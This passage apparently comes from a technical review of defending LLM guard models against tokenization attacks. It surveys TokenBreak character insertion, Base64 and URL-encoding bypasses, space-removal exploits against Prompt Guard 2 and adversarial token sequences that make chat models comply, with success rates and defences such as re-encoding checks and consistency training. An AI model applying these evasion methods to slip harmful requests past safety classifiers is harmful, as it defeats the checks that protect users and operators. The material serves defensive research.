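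Combining the two versions can also increase false positives. If each version alone wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the combination flags between 1% and 2%, depending on how far the errors overlap. To stay at 1%, an operator has to raise the threshold, which loses some of the extra detection. Benign test data can hide false positives. The scanner that Louck and colleagues built blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it blocked 12% of 50 harmless texts they had chosen to be difficult, with errors concentrated in Hebrew policy text, code and step-by-step tutorials.

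The second score adds only modest computation, because it is needed only when normalisation has changed the text. A large gap between the two scores may itself be a warning sign, which an operator can use as an alarm.

### Alterations and encodings that pass through

A normaliser repairs only the alterations its rules cover. A look-alike character missing from its table, a new abbreviation or a paraphrase passes through unchanged. Scoring both the original and normalised versions doesn't help if the guard misclassifies both. An adaptive attacker can look for alterations the rules don't cover.

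Encoded text can get past a normaliser because it looks like valid plain text. Base64 writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and URL-encoding replaces characters with percent signs and numbers. The scanner that Louck and colleagues tested caught look-alikes, zero-width characters, full-width letters and HTML character codes, but it missed instructions in Base64 or URL-encoding and caught only some identifiers split across several fields. A capable language model may decode encoded text on its own, so the target can understand a message that its guard treated as meaningless.

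Louck and colleagues suggest running decoders before the scan, repeating them until the text stops changing, and scanning again at every level, but they did not test layered encodings. Decoding everything would be wasteful, since ordinary traffic contains Base64 for images and attachments, and some ordinary strings happen to decode into nonsense. An operator would need limits on size and depth, and a rule for content that exceeds them. The guard should receive the decoded text as an additional copy, because the target still needs the original string when a user asks what a Base64 string means.

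## Choosing, translating and checking the tokenization

Normalisation leaves many altered words unrepaired, because a table of characters can't show whether an extra letter is a mistake. The tokenizer must then split a string that isn't in its vocabulary, and the three common algorithms do this differently. One may keep a familiar word inside the string as a single token while another breaks it up. Developers can therefore choose a guard whose tokenizer is more likely to keep such words whole, or run a second tokenizer in front of an existing guard. Services that accept token numbers directly have a separate problem, which a simple check mostly solves.

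### How three algorithms cut the same string

Suppose a toy vocabulary contains the 26 letters plus "th", "the", "then", "ig", "igh", "ight" and "night", and someone types "thenight", forgetting the space. English readers will recognise "night" at the end, but whether a guard model receives the token "night" depends on the tokenization algorithm.

WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the string, then repeats this on the remainder. Here "t", "th", "the" and "then" all match, so it takes "then". The remainder, "ight", is also an entry, so the result is then | ight. WordPiece never revises a choice, so it can't produce "night" after taking the n as part of "then".

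Byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a training corpus. It keeps these merge rules in the order it learned them. To cut a new string, it starts again from single characters and applies the rules in that order. Suppose the toy tokenizer learned these seven:

1. t + h → th
2. th + e → the
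3. i + g → ig
4. ig + h → igh
5. igh + t → ight
6. the + n → then
7. n + ight → night

The first five rules turn "thenight" into the | n | ight. The sixth gives then | ight, and the seventh can't apply because the n has already been merged. If the tokenizer had learned the last two rules in the opposite order, the result would have been the | night. So whether BPE keeps the familiar word depends on which pairs were more frequent in the corpus. Merges also don't have to start at the left. Chester (2025), in *Tokenization Confusion*, traced the word "hello" through the BPE tokenizer of a Qwen model, which first joined "e" and "l", then "l" and "o", and attached the "h" last.

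Unigram gives every vocabulary entry a probability and chooses the whole segmentation with the highest product:

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}(x)} \prod_i p(t_i).$$

Let "the" have probability 0.05, "then" 0.005, "night" 0.002 and "ight" 0.00001, and let each single letter have 0.001. "Ight" gets a very low value because it seldom occurs outside words that have their own entries. The three most relevant candidates are:

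- the | night: 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001
- then | ight: 0.005 × 0.00001 = 0.00000005
- the | n | ight: 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000005

The first is 2,000 times as probable as the second, so Unigram returns "the" and "night". Unigram compares complete segmentations, so a cut that begins well but leaves a rare fragment scores badly overall. Each additional token also multiplies the score by another small probability, which favours a few common pieces over many rare ones.

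A real tokenizer can find the best segmentation without listing every one. The Viterbi algorithm works through the string from left to right and keeps only the best segmentation up to each position. It adds log-probabilities instead of multiplying tiny probabilities, which is easier for a computer. In one tokenizer file that Chester examined, "their" has a log-probability of about −9.81, or roughly one in 18,000.

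### What HiddenLayer measured

In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) found that this difference between tokenizers matters a great deal for small guards. All three work at HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems. Their attack adds characters to selected words so that the guard's tokenizer splits them differently while the intended reader still understands them.

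They tested nine small classifiers on three tasks (detecting prompt injection, toxic language and spam), with 1,000 samples per classifier. Each sample that a classifier flagged in its original form counted as an attempt, which succeeded if the classifier no longer flagged the altered version. The table includes their proposed defence, token translation, which the next part explains.

| Classifiers | Token translation | Attack success rate |
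|---|---|---|
| Unigram | No | 0% |
| BPE | No | 2.09% to 25.26% |
| WordPiece | No | 11.90% to 78.93% |
| BPE and WordPiece, mean | No | 33.09% |
| BPE and WordPiece, mean | Yes | 12.63% |
| WordPiece, spam detection | Yes | 29.74% |

The ranges are so wide that the best WordPiece classifier missed fewer altered samples than the worst BPE classifier, so the algorithm doesn't predict how badly a particular guard will do. Still, no Unigram classifier missed any, which is a strong result for a defence that requires no retraining.

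A success here means only that the classifier mislabeled the text. Evans and colleagues tested whether altered text still worked on its target by putting a BPE guard in front of a language model and trying three examples. The guard caught all three originals and missed all three altered versions, and the model responded to both versions in the same way. They report that the model produced nothing undesirable in that test. The target of spam is a person, who may trust a message because it got through the filter.

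They recommend finding out which model family a guard belongs to and preferring one with a Unigram tokenizer. A company that hasn't yet chosen a small guard can do this with almost no extra effort.

### Translating the pieces into the guard's vocabulary

An operator who already uses a BPE or WordPiece guard can't simply swap its tokenizer. The guard's lookup table maps each token number to a vector, and the same number means something else in another vocabulary. Token 500 might be "garden" in one vocabulary and a comma in the other.

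HiddenLayer's defence avoids this by translating between tokenizers. A Unigram tokenizer first splits the text, then a program looks up each piece's spelling in the guard's vocabulary and passes the matching token number to the guard. In the toy example, a WordPiece guard would receive its tokens for "the" and "night" instead of the "then" and "ight" its own tokenizer would produce. The guard's weights don't change. If a piece isn't in the guard's vocabulary, the program needs a fallback, such as letting the guard's own tokenizer split it further.

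Translation lowered the mean attack success rate by about 62%, from 33.09% to 12.63%. Nearly three in ten altered spam messages still got through, compared with an average of about 9% for the other five classifiers, assuming 12.63% is a plain average over all six. One likely reason is that translation recovers the familiar word but leaves the added characters next to it as a stray token, which may be enough to change the verdict of a guard that was close to its threshold.

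All of these figures come from samples that a guard should flag, so they don't show how many harmless texts a translated guard would flag, or how many unaltered harmful ones it would start to miss. There is reason to expect some loss of accuracy, because a guard trained with WordPiece has only received words split WordPiece's way. When Unigram splits a word differently, the translated sequence is a non-canonical tokenization for that guard, so the defence itself creates the kind of input that makes models less reliable. Both algorithms will usually keep common English words whole, since both vocabularies contain them. Their splits are more likely to differ on names, technical terms and languages that take up little of either vocabulary.

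Differences between vocabularies can also cause errors. WordPiece vocabularies normally mark pieces that continue a word, whereas Unigram vocabularies usually mark pieces that begin one, so the program has to convert between the two conventions. Some guards also lower-case all text and have no vocabulary entries with capitals. Unless the program lower-cases the text too, it will fail to find words at the start of sentences and will split them into fragments.

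Before relying on the defence, an operator can measure how translation affects the guard's false-positive rate. This involves scoring a large sample of harmless traffic with the guard's own tokens and again with translated ones, then comparing the false-positive rates at the chosen threshold.

### Is it the tokenizer or the model?

In HiddenLayer's tests, the Unigram classifiers belonged to the DeBERTa family, the BPE classifiers to RoBERTa, and the WordPiece classifiers to BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that tokenizer and family "come as a pair". The families also differ in architecture and pretraining, and the classifiers' developers fine-tuned them on different data, so comparing the classifiers can't show how much of the gap comes from the tokenizer.

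The translation experiment gives better evidence on this point because it changes only the segmentation and leaves the rest of the model alone. Since that change stopped more than half of the successful attacks, the segmentation must cause a good part of the weakness. The result doesn't show that the tokenizer explains all of it, or that a BERT model trained from the start with a Unigram tokenizer would have scored 0%.

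Training can also close the gap between tokenizer families, at least for some alterations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a DistilBERT guard with a WordPiece tokenizer and a DeBERTa-v3 guard with a Unigram tokenizer on the same 27,093 prompts, five times each. They tested both on 405 prompt injections with look-alike letters, invisible characters or symbols in place of letters. The WordPiece guard caught 98.8% and the Unigram guard 98.7%.

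The training data included the same kinds of alteration as the test, so the result doesn't show how the guard would handle unfamiliar ones, and HiddenLayer's alteration wasn't among those included. The test may also have been easy, since a much simpler classifier that only weighs single words and pairs of words caught 96.5%. The prompts probably contained plenty of unaltered clues. But the result shows that a WordPiece guard doesn't always fail on altered text.

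HiddenLayer did not test larger generative guards. Developers build these on chat models, and the five open model families that Chester checked (DeepSeek, Llama, Phi, Gemma and Qwen) all use BPE, so anyone who wants Unigram is mostly limited to small encoders. A model with billions of parameters may well recognise a word from its fragments more often than RoBERTa does. But in Russian tests by Oblakov and colleagues, other alterations raised Qwen3Guard's miss rate by a similar amount at every model size. How well HiddenLayer's alteration works on a large guard is still unknown.

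### Prompt Guard 2 and the limits of Unigram

Unigram can recover a familiar word only if its letters are still adjacent and in order. If someone types "nihgt", no segmentation will produce "night". Look-alike letters and punctuation inside a word have the same effect. Unigram can also miss an intact word when a segmentation that joins some of its letters to neighbouring ones is more probable.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a widely used example. Its 86-million-parameter version is built on mDeBERTa, a multilingual version of DeBERTa, and has a Unigram tokenizer. Meta also modified the tokenizer to resist inserted whitespace and fragmented tokens. Cisco had reported in 2024 that a simple change of spacing and punctuation cut the first Prompt Guard's detections from all 450 malicious prompts to one.

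Chester read the new tokenizer's configuration file and found that the tokenizer removes all spaces. It first reduces each run of spaces to one and deletes it, then applies the Unicode form NFKC, then deletes spaces and applies NFKC again. The second deletion makes sense because it can remove the ordinary spaces that NFKC produces from several special kinds of space. "Hi there" becomes "hithere" before Unigram splits the text into tokens.

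This gives complete protection against one alteration, adding or removing ordinary spaces. Two texts that differ only in those spaces become the same string, so they get the same tokens and the same score.

In exchange, the guard loses the boundaries between words, so "a part" and "apart" become the same input. Suppose "apart" has probability 0.0005, "a" has 0.02 and "part" has 0.001. The pair then has probability 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, which is lower than that of the single word, so the guard receives "apart" even when the writer meant "a part". Tokens can also form from the end of one word and the start of the next. Chester showed that well-chosen neighbouring words can break up a revealing word in this way and turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Chester also showed that a chat model with a BPE tokenizer can still understand the text, because its tokenizer keeps the spaces.

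A tokenizer that resists HiddenLayer's alteration is vulnerable to a different one. Chester gives no success rate and no formula for writing text that targets will always accept and understand. It was easy to see when the guard had failed, but much harder to tell how reliably the target would act on the text.

Meta's published results also don't show how much its tokenizer change helped. Meta credits the second version's much higher detection rate to a new training objective, and the training data changed as well. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Meta would have to train the same model with and without the change and compare the two on altered text.

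Prompt Guard 2 did far worse in independent testing than the 97.5% that Meta reported on its own benchmark. At its default threshold, it caught 36.9% of the unaltered injections in Shire and Kim's test and 32.4% of the altered ones. The one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 42.0% and 48.4%, respectively. Much of Prompt Guard 2's shortfall probably comes from a difference in definitions. Meta trained it to flag only open attempts to override earlier instructions, and just 29% of the injections in Shire and Kim's test are of that type. The rest use role play, false context and other methods. The altered prompts also aren't matched copies of the unaltered ones, so the 4.5-point difference in Prompt Guard 2's results doesn't measure the effect of alteration.

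### When the input arrives as token numbers

The attacks described so far change the text and let the tokenizer work normally. A sender with token-level access can instead leave the text unchanged and submit a non-canonical tokenization of it. Choosing a different tokenization algorithm doesn't help, because the sender bypasses the algorithm.

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (*Adversarial Tokenization*, 2025) tested two generative guards under these conditions. Because Llama Guard shares a tokenizer with the chat model Llama 3, and ShieldGemma shares one with Gemma 2, the researchers could search for segmentations that made a chat model comply with a harmful request, then give the same tokens to the matching guard. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in three public datasets that each guard judged safe at a threshold of 0.5.

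| Guard | Request set | Canonical tokens | Altered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AdvBench | 3.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama Guard | Malicious | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama Guard | Masterkey | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| ShieldGemma | AdvBench | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| ShieldGemma | Malicious | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| ShieldGemma | Masterkey | 80.0 | 86.7 |

The miss rates rose in every row, although the search targeted the chat models, not the guards. A search that targeted both would presumably raise them further. Segmentation explains little of ShieldGemma's high rates, since that model already passed more than half of the requests in canonical form.

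The remedy is to decode the tokens into text and encode that text again:

$$t' = \mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(t)).$$

The result is the canonical tokenization whatever the sender submitted. If someone sends the toy BPE tokenizer the pair n | ight, decoding gives "night" and encoding gives the single token "night". The operator can also compare the two sequences. The test

$$\mathrm{encode}(\mathrm{decode}(t)) = t$$

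succeeds when the input was already canonical and fails when it wasn't. It costs one pass through the tokenizer, which is trivial next to running a model. After a failure, the operator can reject the request or quietly use the repaired tokens.

Whichever model it protects, the repair should happen before the input reaches either the guard or the target, so that both receive $t'$. If only the guard receives $t'$, it will judge the request as well as it judges any ordinary text, but the target will still process the odd tokens, which make it less likely to refuse whatever the guard misses.

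### Checking the whole conversation

The test must cover the full sequence that the model will receive. In the toy example, "n" and "ight" are each canonical on their own, so a program that checks them separately will accept both, even though together they aren't the canonical form of "night". The same can happen wherever a user's message meets the template, the fixed text and markers that an application puts around each turn.

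*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing how well language models resist attacks, measures how often checking the whole conversation makes a difference. It uses the check to discard attacks that work on token numbers but that nobody could send as text. Earlier toolboxes checked only the attacker's fragment. In 3,000 runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, checking the whole conversation caught 2% more impossible sequences, and the extra ones turned up in 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check could not be produced from text. A defender who checked fragment by fragment would wrongly accept those sequences as canonical.

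The full check can also fail when there is no attack. An application that tokenizes each message separately and joins the results will create non-canonical sequences where the messages meet. Cutting a long document at a fixed number of tokens may leave half a word at the edge. Language models can also write non-canonical tokens, as Wolf and colleagues note, so a conversation history stored as token numbers may contain some that the assistant produced. An operator who intends to reject requests that fail the check should first run it on ordinary traffic and fix any failures the application causes.

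A chat template uses special tokens to mark where a user's turn begins and ends. If decoding writes these markers out as ordinary characters, they become indistinguishable from the same characters typed by a user, and a later encoding step may turn the typed ones into real markers. It is safer to re-encode the contents of each message with special tokens switched off, then add the template, and then test the complete sequence.

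### What re-encoding loses

Geh and colleagues call re-encoding a complete solution if decoding loses no information, but they show that decoding does lose some in current models. Gemma 2, for example, has two token numbers for the letter q, so the decoded text doesn't show which one the sender used. They count 8,381 such pairs of tokens in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

The problem is smaller than these figures suggest, because they count pairs. In Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, a single group of about 790 that all decode to the same string would account for the whole total. These are probably tokens that hold only part of a multi-byte character, so each gives the same replacement symbol when decoded separately. A program that decodes to raw bytes instead of displayable text would keep them apart. Genuine duplicates like Gemma's q would remain, but the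 encoder always picks the same one of the two, so it still produces a single standard sequence.

Re-encoding also harms users with a legitimate need for token-level access. Geh and colleagues mention fine-tuning and embedding jobs (an embedding is a vector that represents a text, used in search, for example). Unusual segmentations can also improve a model's results. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting text into single characters improved results on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14%, and that grouping digits from the right, as in 1|234|567, improved arithmetic with large numbers by 33%. Re-encoding would remove both gains without the user being told. A provider could keep token-level access for approved accounts and still run the guard on the canonical version, but the target would then receive a different tokenization from the one the guard checked.

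A service that accepts only text already has this defence, so the main concern is whether a newer interface lets users bypass it.

The defence doesn't protect open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because they can delete the check along with the guard. Geh and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to how developers train for safety. Pretraining is so extensive that the meaning of a text carries over to many of its segmentations, while safety training comes later, uses comparatively little data and covers only the canonical segmentations. They suggest that a full solution may require making safety part of pretraining, but they didn't test this, and doing so would be expensive.

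### Guards that read characters or bytes

A guard can also use single bytes as tokens instead of subwords. Each text then has exactly one segmentation, and an inserted letter adds one token without changing the others. For example, "Thenight" and "night" end in the same five tokens.

The idea is older than today's guard models. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of how people evade hate-speech detectors, points out that a word-based classifier treats a word with a space inside it as two unknown words. It predicts that added or missing spaces will have little effect on character-based classifiers.

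*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known system of this kind, a Google service that publishers and online platforms use to score comments for toxicity. Its model, a Charformer, takes in bytes and learns within the network how to group them. It did better than strong baselines in tests on text that people had disguised but others could still read, emoji-based hate and mixtures of languages. The developers then put it into production, which shows that a byte-level guard can handle real traffic.

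It doesn't show how much the byte input contributed, because the model also differed from its competitors in other ways. The tests also didn't include an adaptive attacker. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after 31 December 2026, so it won't be available for new comparisons after that.

Byte-level guards also need more computation. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a byte sequence is about four times as long. Attention compares every position with every other, so it needs about sixteen times as many comparisons. Russian text needs even more computation because each letter takes two bytes. Lees and colleagues had to develop techniques to make their model fast enough. Longer sequences also mean that less text fits into a guard's window.

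Character clean-up still matters for a guard that reads bytes. A Cyrillic "а" has different bytes from a Latin "a", and an invisible character adds bytes that a reader never notices. The guard has to learn to ignore these differences, or the application has to remove them first.

### Guards that share the target's tokens

The remaining option is to give the guard the same input as the target, either by using the same tokenizer for both or by running the guard on the target's internal activations. When an attack alters the text, this removes the tokenizer mismatch that Chester's method against Prompt Guard 2 depends on.

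A guard that receives the same tokens as its target can still misjudge them. In tests by Geh and colleagues, Llama Guard had the same tokenizer as its target but missed about five times as many AdvBench requests when the segmentation changed. Guards that use activations have a similar weakness. A harmfulness probe that Wolf and colleagues trained on canonically tokenized text lost much of its accuracy on other segmentations.

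Re-encoding fixes this failure for both kinds of guard if it happens before the target starts processing. Altered spelling is harder to handle because the canonical tokens of an altered word are still unfamiliar. Sharing those tokens only ensures that the guard and target start from the same fragments.

A company that rents a closed model through an API can't read the model's activations and may not have its tokenizer. A guard that depends on the target's internals also needs retesting, and perhaps retraining, whenever the target changes, so the operator can't update the two separately. For operators who run their own models, an activation-based guard adds little computation, because the target has to process the text anyway.

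## Training on many segmentations of the same text

Re-encoding can't repair a misspelling, and anyone running an open-weight model can skip that step. Developers can instead split each training text into tokens in many ways and train the model to respond to every version alike.

The main experiments all used generative models, which answer questions or reply to requests. None involved training a guard model with a fixed set of labels, so any conclusion about guard models is partly an inference.

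### How to sample segmentations

The idea comes from machine translation. In *Subword Regularization*, Kudo (2018) sampled a new segmentation of each source sentence and its translation at every training update, so the model might receive "books" as one token one time and as "book" and "s" the next. The method helped most with small training sets and with text from fields outside the training data.

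Kudo's sampler uses the probabilities of a Unigram tokenizer. If $P(t)$ is the Unigram probability of segmentation $t$, the sampler picks $t$ with probability

$$\frac{P(t)^{\beta}}{\sum_{t' \in \mathcal{T}(x)} P(t')^{\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler favors more probable segmentations. In the toy Unigram example, `the | night` was 2,000 times as probable as `then | ight`. With $\beta = 1$, the sampler picks it 2,000 times as often, and with $\beta = 0.1$, a value Kudo used in some experiments, only about 2.1 times as often. With $\beta = 0$, every segmentation is equally likely.

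BPE-dropout, from 2020, randomly skips some of BPE's merges. The toy BPE tokenizer builds "night" by joining "n" and "ight" last, so skipping that merge leaves n | ight. Similarly, MaxMatch-dropout sometimes ignores the longest matching entry in WordPiece. If it ignores "then" at the start of "thenight", WordPiece takes "the" instead, followed by "night".

BPE-dropout is awkward to add to a finished model. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, point out that it needs the tokenizer's list of merges and can produce tokens that aren't in the model's vocabulary. The number of splits it adds is also hard to control. When Steger and colleagues applied it 50,000 times to one sentence, skipping half of the merges on average, the number of added splits ranged from 6 to 44.

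StochasTok avoids these problems by starting from the finished tokens:

1. Tokenize the text normally.
2. Pick a token at random and replace it with two vocabulary entries that join to make it, choosing at random if several pairs would do.
3. Repeat this for a set fraction of the original number of tokens.

At the default fraction of 0.1, StochasTok makes 20 attempts to split a token in a 200-token text. An attempt does nothing if the token can't be split into two tokens from the vocabulary. The procedure needs only the vocabulary, so it works with any tokenizer, and developers can introduce it late in training. Sims and colleagues trained a small model for 30,000 ordinary steps, then for 2,000 more with StochasTok. After fine-tuning, the model could answer questions about the letters in words almost perfectly, but the same model without the StochasTok steps could not.

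### What StochasTok misses in "revolution"

Because StochasTok splits tokens into pairs, it can miss valid segmentations. In the toy vocabulary with the 26 letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution", no two entries join to make "revolution", so StochasTok would never split the word, although eight other segmentations exist. A real BPE vocabulary usually contains a suitable pair, because BPE builds long tokens by joining shorter ones. Many small guards use Unigram, whose vocabulary may lack such a pair because it comes from pruning a long list of candidates.

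Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains "rev", "ev", "vol" and "olution". StochasTok's only possible first split is now rev | olution. For the second split, it picks one of these two tokens with equal probability. The token "olution" can only become ol | ution, while "rev" can become re | v or r | ev. The table compares the resulting probabilities with an even choice among all three-token segmentations.

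| Segmentation | StochasTok | Even choice |
|---|---|---|
| rev, ol, ution | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| re, v, olution | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| r, ev, olution | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| re, vol, ution | 0 | 1/4 |

The first row shows StochasTok's bias. Its segmentation is too common because "olution" has only one split, which gets the whole share for "olution". The last row shows StochasTok's incomplete coverage. To reach re | vol | ution in two steps, StochasTok would have to pass through "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues use the same missing segmentation as their example. An attacker who can choose tokens directly can use this segmentation.

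They propose two samplers that fix both problems. StochasTok-Uni sets the number of splits for each token as StochasTok does, then samples uniformly from all the ways to split the token that many times. Uniform-K sets only the total number of splits and samples uniformly from segmentations of the whole input, including those with tokens that cross the canonical boundaries. They also test a plain Uniform sampler, which doesn't limit the number of splits and so tends to produce very small pieces.

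The program can choose evenly among segmentations without listing them all. It counts the ways to finish the text from each position, then picks each token in proportion to the number of ways to continue after it. In the original toy vocabulary, one segmentation of "revolution" is the whole word, four start with "re" and four start with "r". The program therefore picks these openings with probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, which makes all nine segmentations equally likely. A compact graph lets the program do this for long texts, because segmentations that reach the same position have the same possible continuations, which the graph stores only once.

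### Random and adversarial segmentations in Llama-1b

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1b, a model with one billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions such as which of four words contains the most b's. They drew ten segmentations of each of the 10,000 training questions. The table shows accuracy on questions with their canonical segmentation, and the change in accuracy when the segmentation was chosen uniformly at random from all possible ones.

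| Training segmentations | Splits per token | Canonical accuracy (%) | Change under random segmentation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 1 | 95.0 | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8 | −8.8 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 1 | 95.0 | +1.4 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 1 | 94.8 | +2.8 |
| Uniform | no limit | 92.8 | +6.0 |

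Training on many segmentations barely reduced performance on canonical text. With one split per token, even StochasTok removed nearly all of the performance loss. Some models did better on randomly segmented questions than on canonical ones, probably because the questions are about letters, which smaller tokens expose. A guard model's task would not benefit in this way.

A search for the worst segmentation did much more damage. It reduced the canonically trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, while the model trained with Uniform-K still scored 69.6%. Even so, the Uniform-K model got about three in ten questions wrong, compared with about one in twenty on canonical text.

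Training on a wider range of segmentations appears to matter more than sampling them evenly. Steger and colleagues built one sampler that kept StochasTok's bias but could also split a token into three, and another that sampled evenly but only from segmentations StochasTok can reach. The first made models more robust, while the second brought no significant improvement. All the samplers did equally well against the easiest version of the attack, and differences appeared only when the search considered larger changes at each step or started from a random segmentation.

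Developers who can't retrain a model can instead put examples with non-standard segmentations in its prompt. With five solved examples in canonical segmentation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 18.8% of questions correctly under adversarial segmentation. When StochasTok segmented the examples, the model answered 50.4% correctly. This protects the model less than fine-tuning does.

### Why the predicted text should stay canonical

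Sims and colleagues apply StochasTok to the whole training sequence, including the text that the model learns to predict. This makes a generative model worse at predicting canonical text. Steger and colleagues pretrained a small model with and without StochasTok, and its perplexity on canonical text (lower is better) was 53.1 with StochasTok and 29.8 without it.

Wolf and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the correct continuation of a sentence is "night", and the training data contain it as one token half of the time and as n | ight the other half. Even a perfect model can't predict which version comes next. It does best by giving each a probability of one half, so its loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.69$ even though it assigns the word itself a probability of one.

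In general, let $X$ be the text to predict, $T$ its randomly sampled tokens and $q$ the sampler's probabilities. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P_\theta(T)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[-\log P_\theta(X)] + \mathbb{E}[H(q(\cdot \mid X))].$$

The left side is the model's average loss on tokens, and the first term on the right is its average loss on the text itself. The entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty about which segmentation the sampler will pick. It depends only on the sampler, so training the model can't remove it.

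The cost disappears when the sampler changes only the prompt. Let $Z$ be the prompt's text and $t^Z$ its random segmentation, and keep the continuation in its canonical form $t_c(X)$. The lowest possible loss is

$$\inf\; \mathbb{E}[-\log P_\theta(t_c(X) \mid t^Z)] = H(X \mid Z),$$

which is the uncertainty about the continuation that remains once the prompt's text is known. Canonical training has exactly the same minimum. The sampler chooses the prompt's segmentation without looking at the continuation, so the choice gives no information about the right answer. A question that contains n | ight has the same answer as one that contains "night". Retokenizing the prompt therefore preserves the label, and training on such variants doesn't ask the model to learn anything false.

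Training on retokenized answers can make a model produce non-canonical tokens. When Wolf and colleagues applied StochasTok heavily to both prompts and answers, OLMo-2-7B became hard to attack, but 42% of the tokens it produced departed from the canonical tokenization of its own text. When they retokenized only the prompts, the figure stayed below 0.1%.

### Matching predictions or internal representations

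Wolf and colleagues use this result in a method they call consistency training. It uses two copies of the same chat model. The reference copy stays frozen and receives each prompt in canonical form. The student copy receives the same prompt with a different segmentation, and training brings its behaviour closer to the reference's. The method needs no labels or written answers, because the reference supplies the behaviour to copy.

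Let $t_c$ be the canonical tokens of a prompt, $t_i$ another segmentation, and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ a reply from the reference model. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the reference and the student give to the next token, the KL consistency loss is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(t_c, t_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \sum_{v \in V} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid t_c, y_{<j}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid t_c, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid t_i, y_{<j})}.$$

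At every position in the reply, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next token $v$. It gives the most weight to tokens with a high probability under the reference, and it is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the reference assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student assigns 0.5 to each, that position adds $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$ to the loss. If the student instead assigns them 0.1 and 0.9, the position adds about 1.76.

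For each prompt, the program samples eight segmentations and trains on the two with the largest losses, along with the canonical version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(d_0 + d_{(1)} + d_{(2)}\right).$$

The canonical term $d_0$ keeps the student's behaviour on ordinary text roughly unchanged. Using only the two worst segmentations saved computation and made no detectable difference to robustness.

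Representation matching compares the models' internal vectors instead of their predictions. Let $h^{\ell}$ be the vector at layer $\ell$ for the last token of the prompt, and $S$ the set of layers to match. The loss is

$$D_{\text{rep}}(t_c, t_i) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\ell \in S} \frac{\lVert h^{\ell}_{\theta}(t_i) - h^{\ell}_{\text{ref}}(t_c) \rVert^2}{\lVert h^{\ell}_{\text{ref}}(t_c) \rVert^2}.$$

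Dividing by the length of the reference vector stops layers with long vectors from dominating the loss. This loss also penalises internal differences that have little effect on the next token. In another version, Wolf and colleagues match the vectors along the reply as well.

### What consistency training did for OLMo-2-7B

The training mixture consisted of 320 harmful requests, each used about five times, and nearly 3,800 ordinary instructions. Wolf and colleagues tested the models on 200 other harmful requests. They searched for a damaging segmentation separately for each trained model, so the attack could adapt to the training. Each request counts as one attempt, which succeeds if the classifier Llama Guard 3 judges the reply unsafe. The last column shows how often each model refused 250 safe prompts that look unsafe.

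| Training | Attack success (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| Reference's own replies, canonical prompts only | 32.5 | 10.2 |
| StochasTok on prompts and answers | 20.5 | 10.8 |
| Supervised tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| KL consistency | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Representation matching | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| KL consistency, shallow variants | 16.5 | not reported |
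| KL consistency, benign prompts only | 31.5 | 4.5 |

Supervised tuning, which used answers from a dataset and sampled refusals, stopped as many attacks as KL consistency. It seems to make the model refuse more safe prompts (23.5%, against 6.8% for KL consistency), but the gap is uncertain. The 23.5% comes from a single training run, and two further runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%. The 6.8% is the average of three runs, one of which reached 9.7%.

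The variants had to be very different from the canonical segmentations. Those in the main experiment averaged 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical ones. With StochasTok's milder sampler, which increased the count by only 28%, attacks still succeeded 16.5% of the time.

One reason may be that a few splits matter far more than most. Wolf and colleagues tried all 526 possible single splits in twenty short sentences and measured how much each changed the untuned base model's loss on the continuation. The median increase was 0.11, and 39% of the splits lowered the loss. But splitting "river" into riv | er in a sentence about a canyon increased it by 4.02. A sampler that makes few splits will often miss the damaging ones that an attacker searches for.

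The training mixture also needed both harmful and benign prompts. Training on benign prompts alone reduced attack success only from 40% to 31.5%, even though it removed about three quarters of the difference between the final-layer vectors of canonical and retokenized harmful prompts. A model trained on harmful prompts alone refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

The absolute attack rates are probably too high. One person checked 56 replies from an earlier round that Llama Guard 3 had judged unsafe, and only 39 helped with the harmful request. A second classifier gave lower rates throughout, but its rates were also lower for every trained model than for the untrained one.

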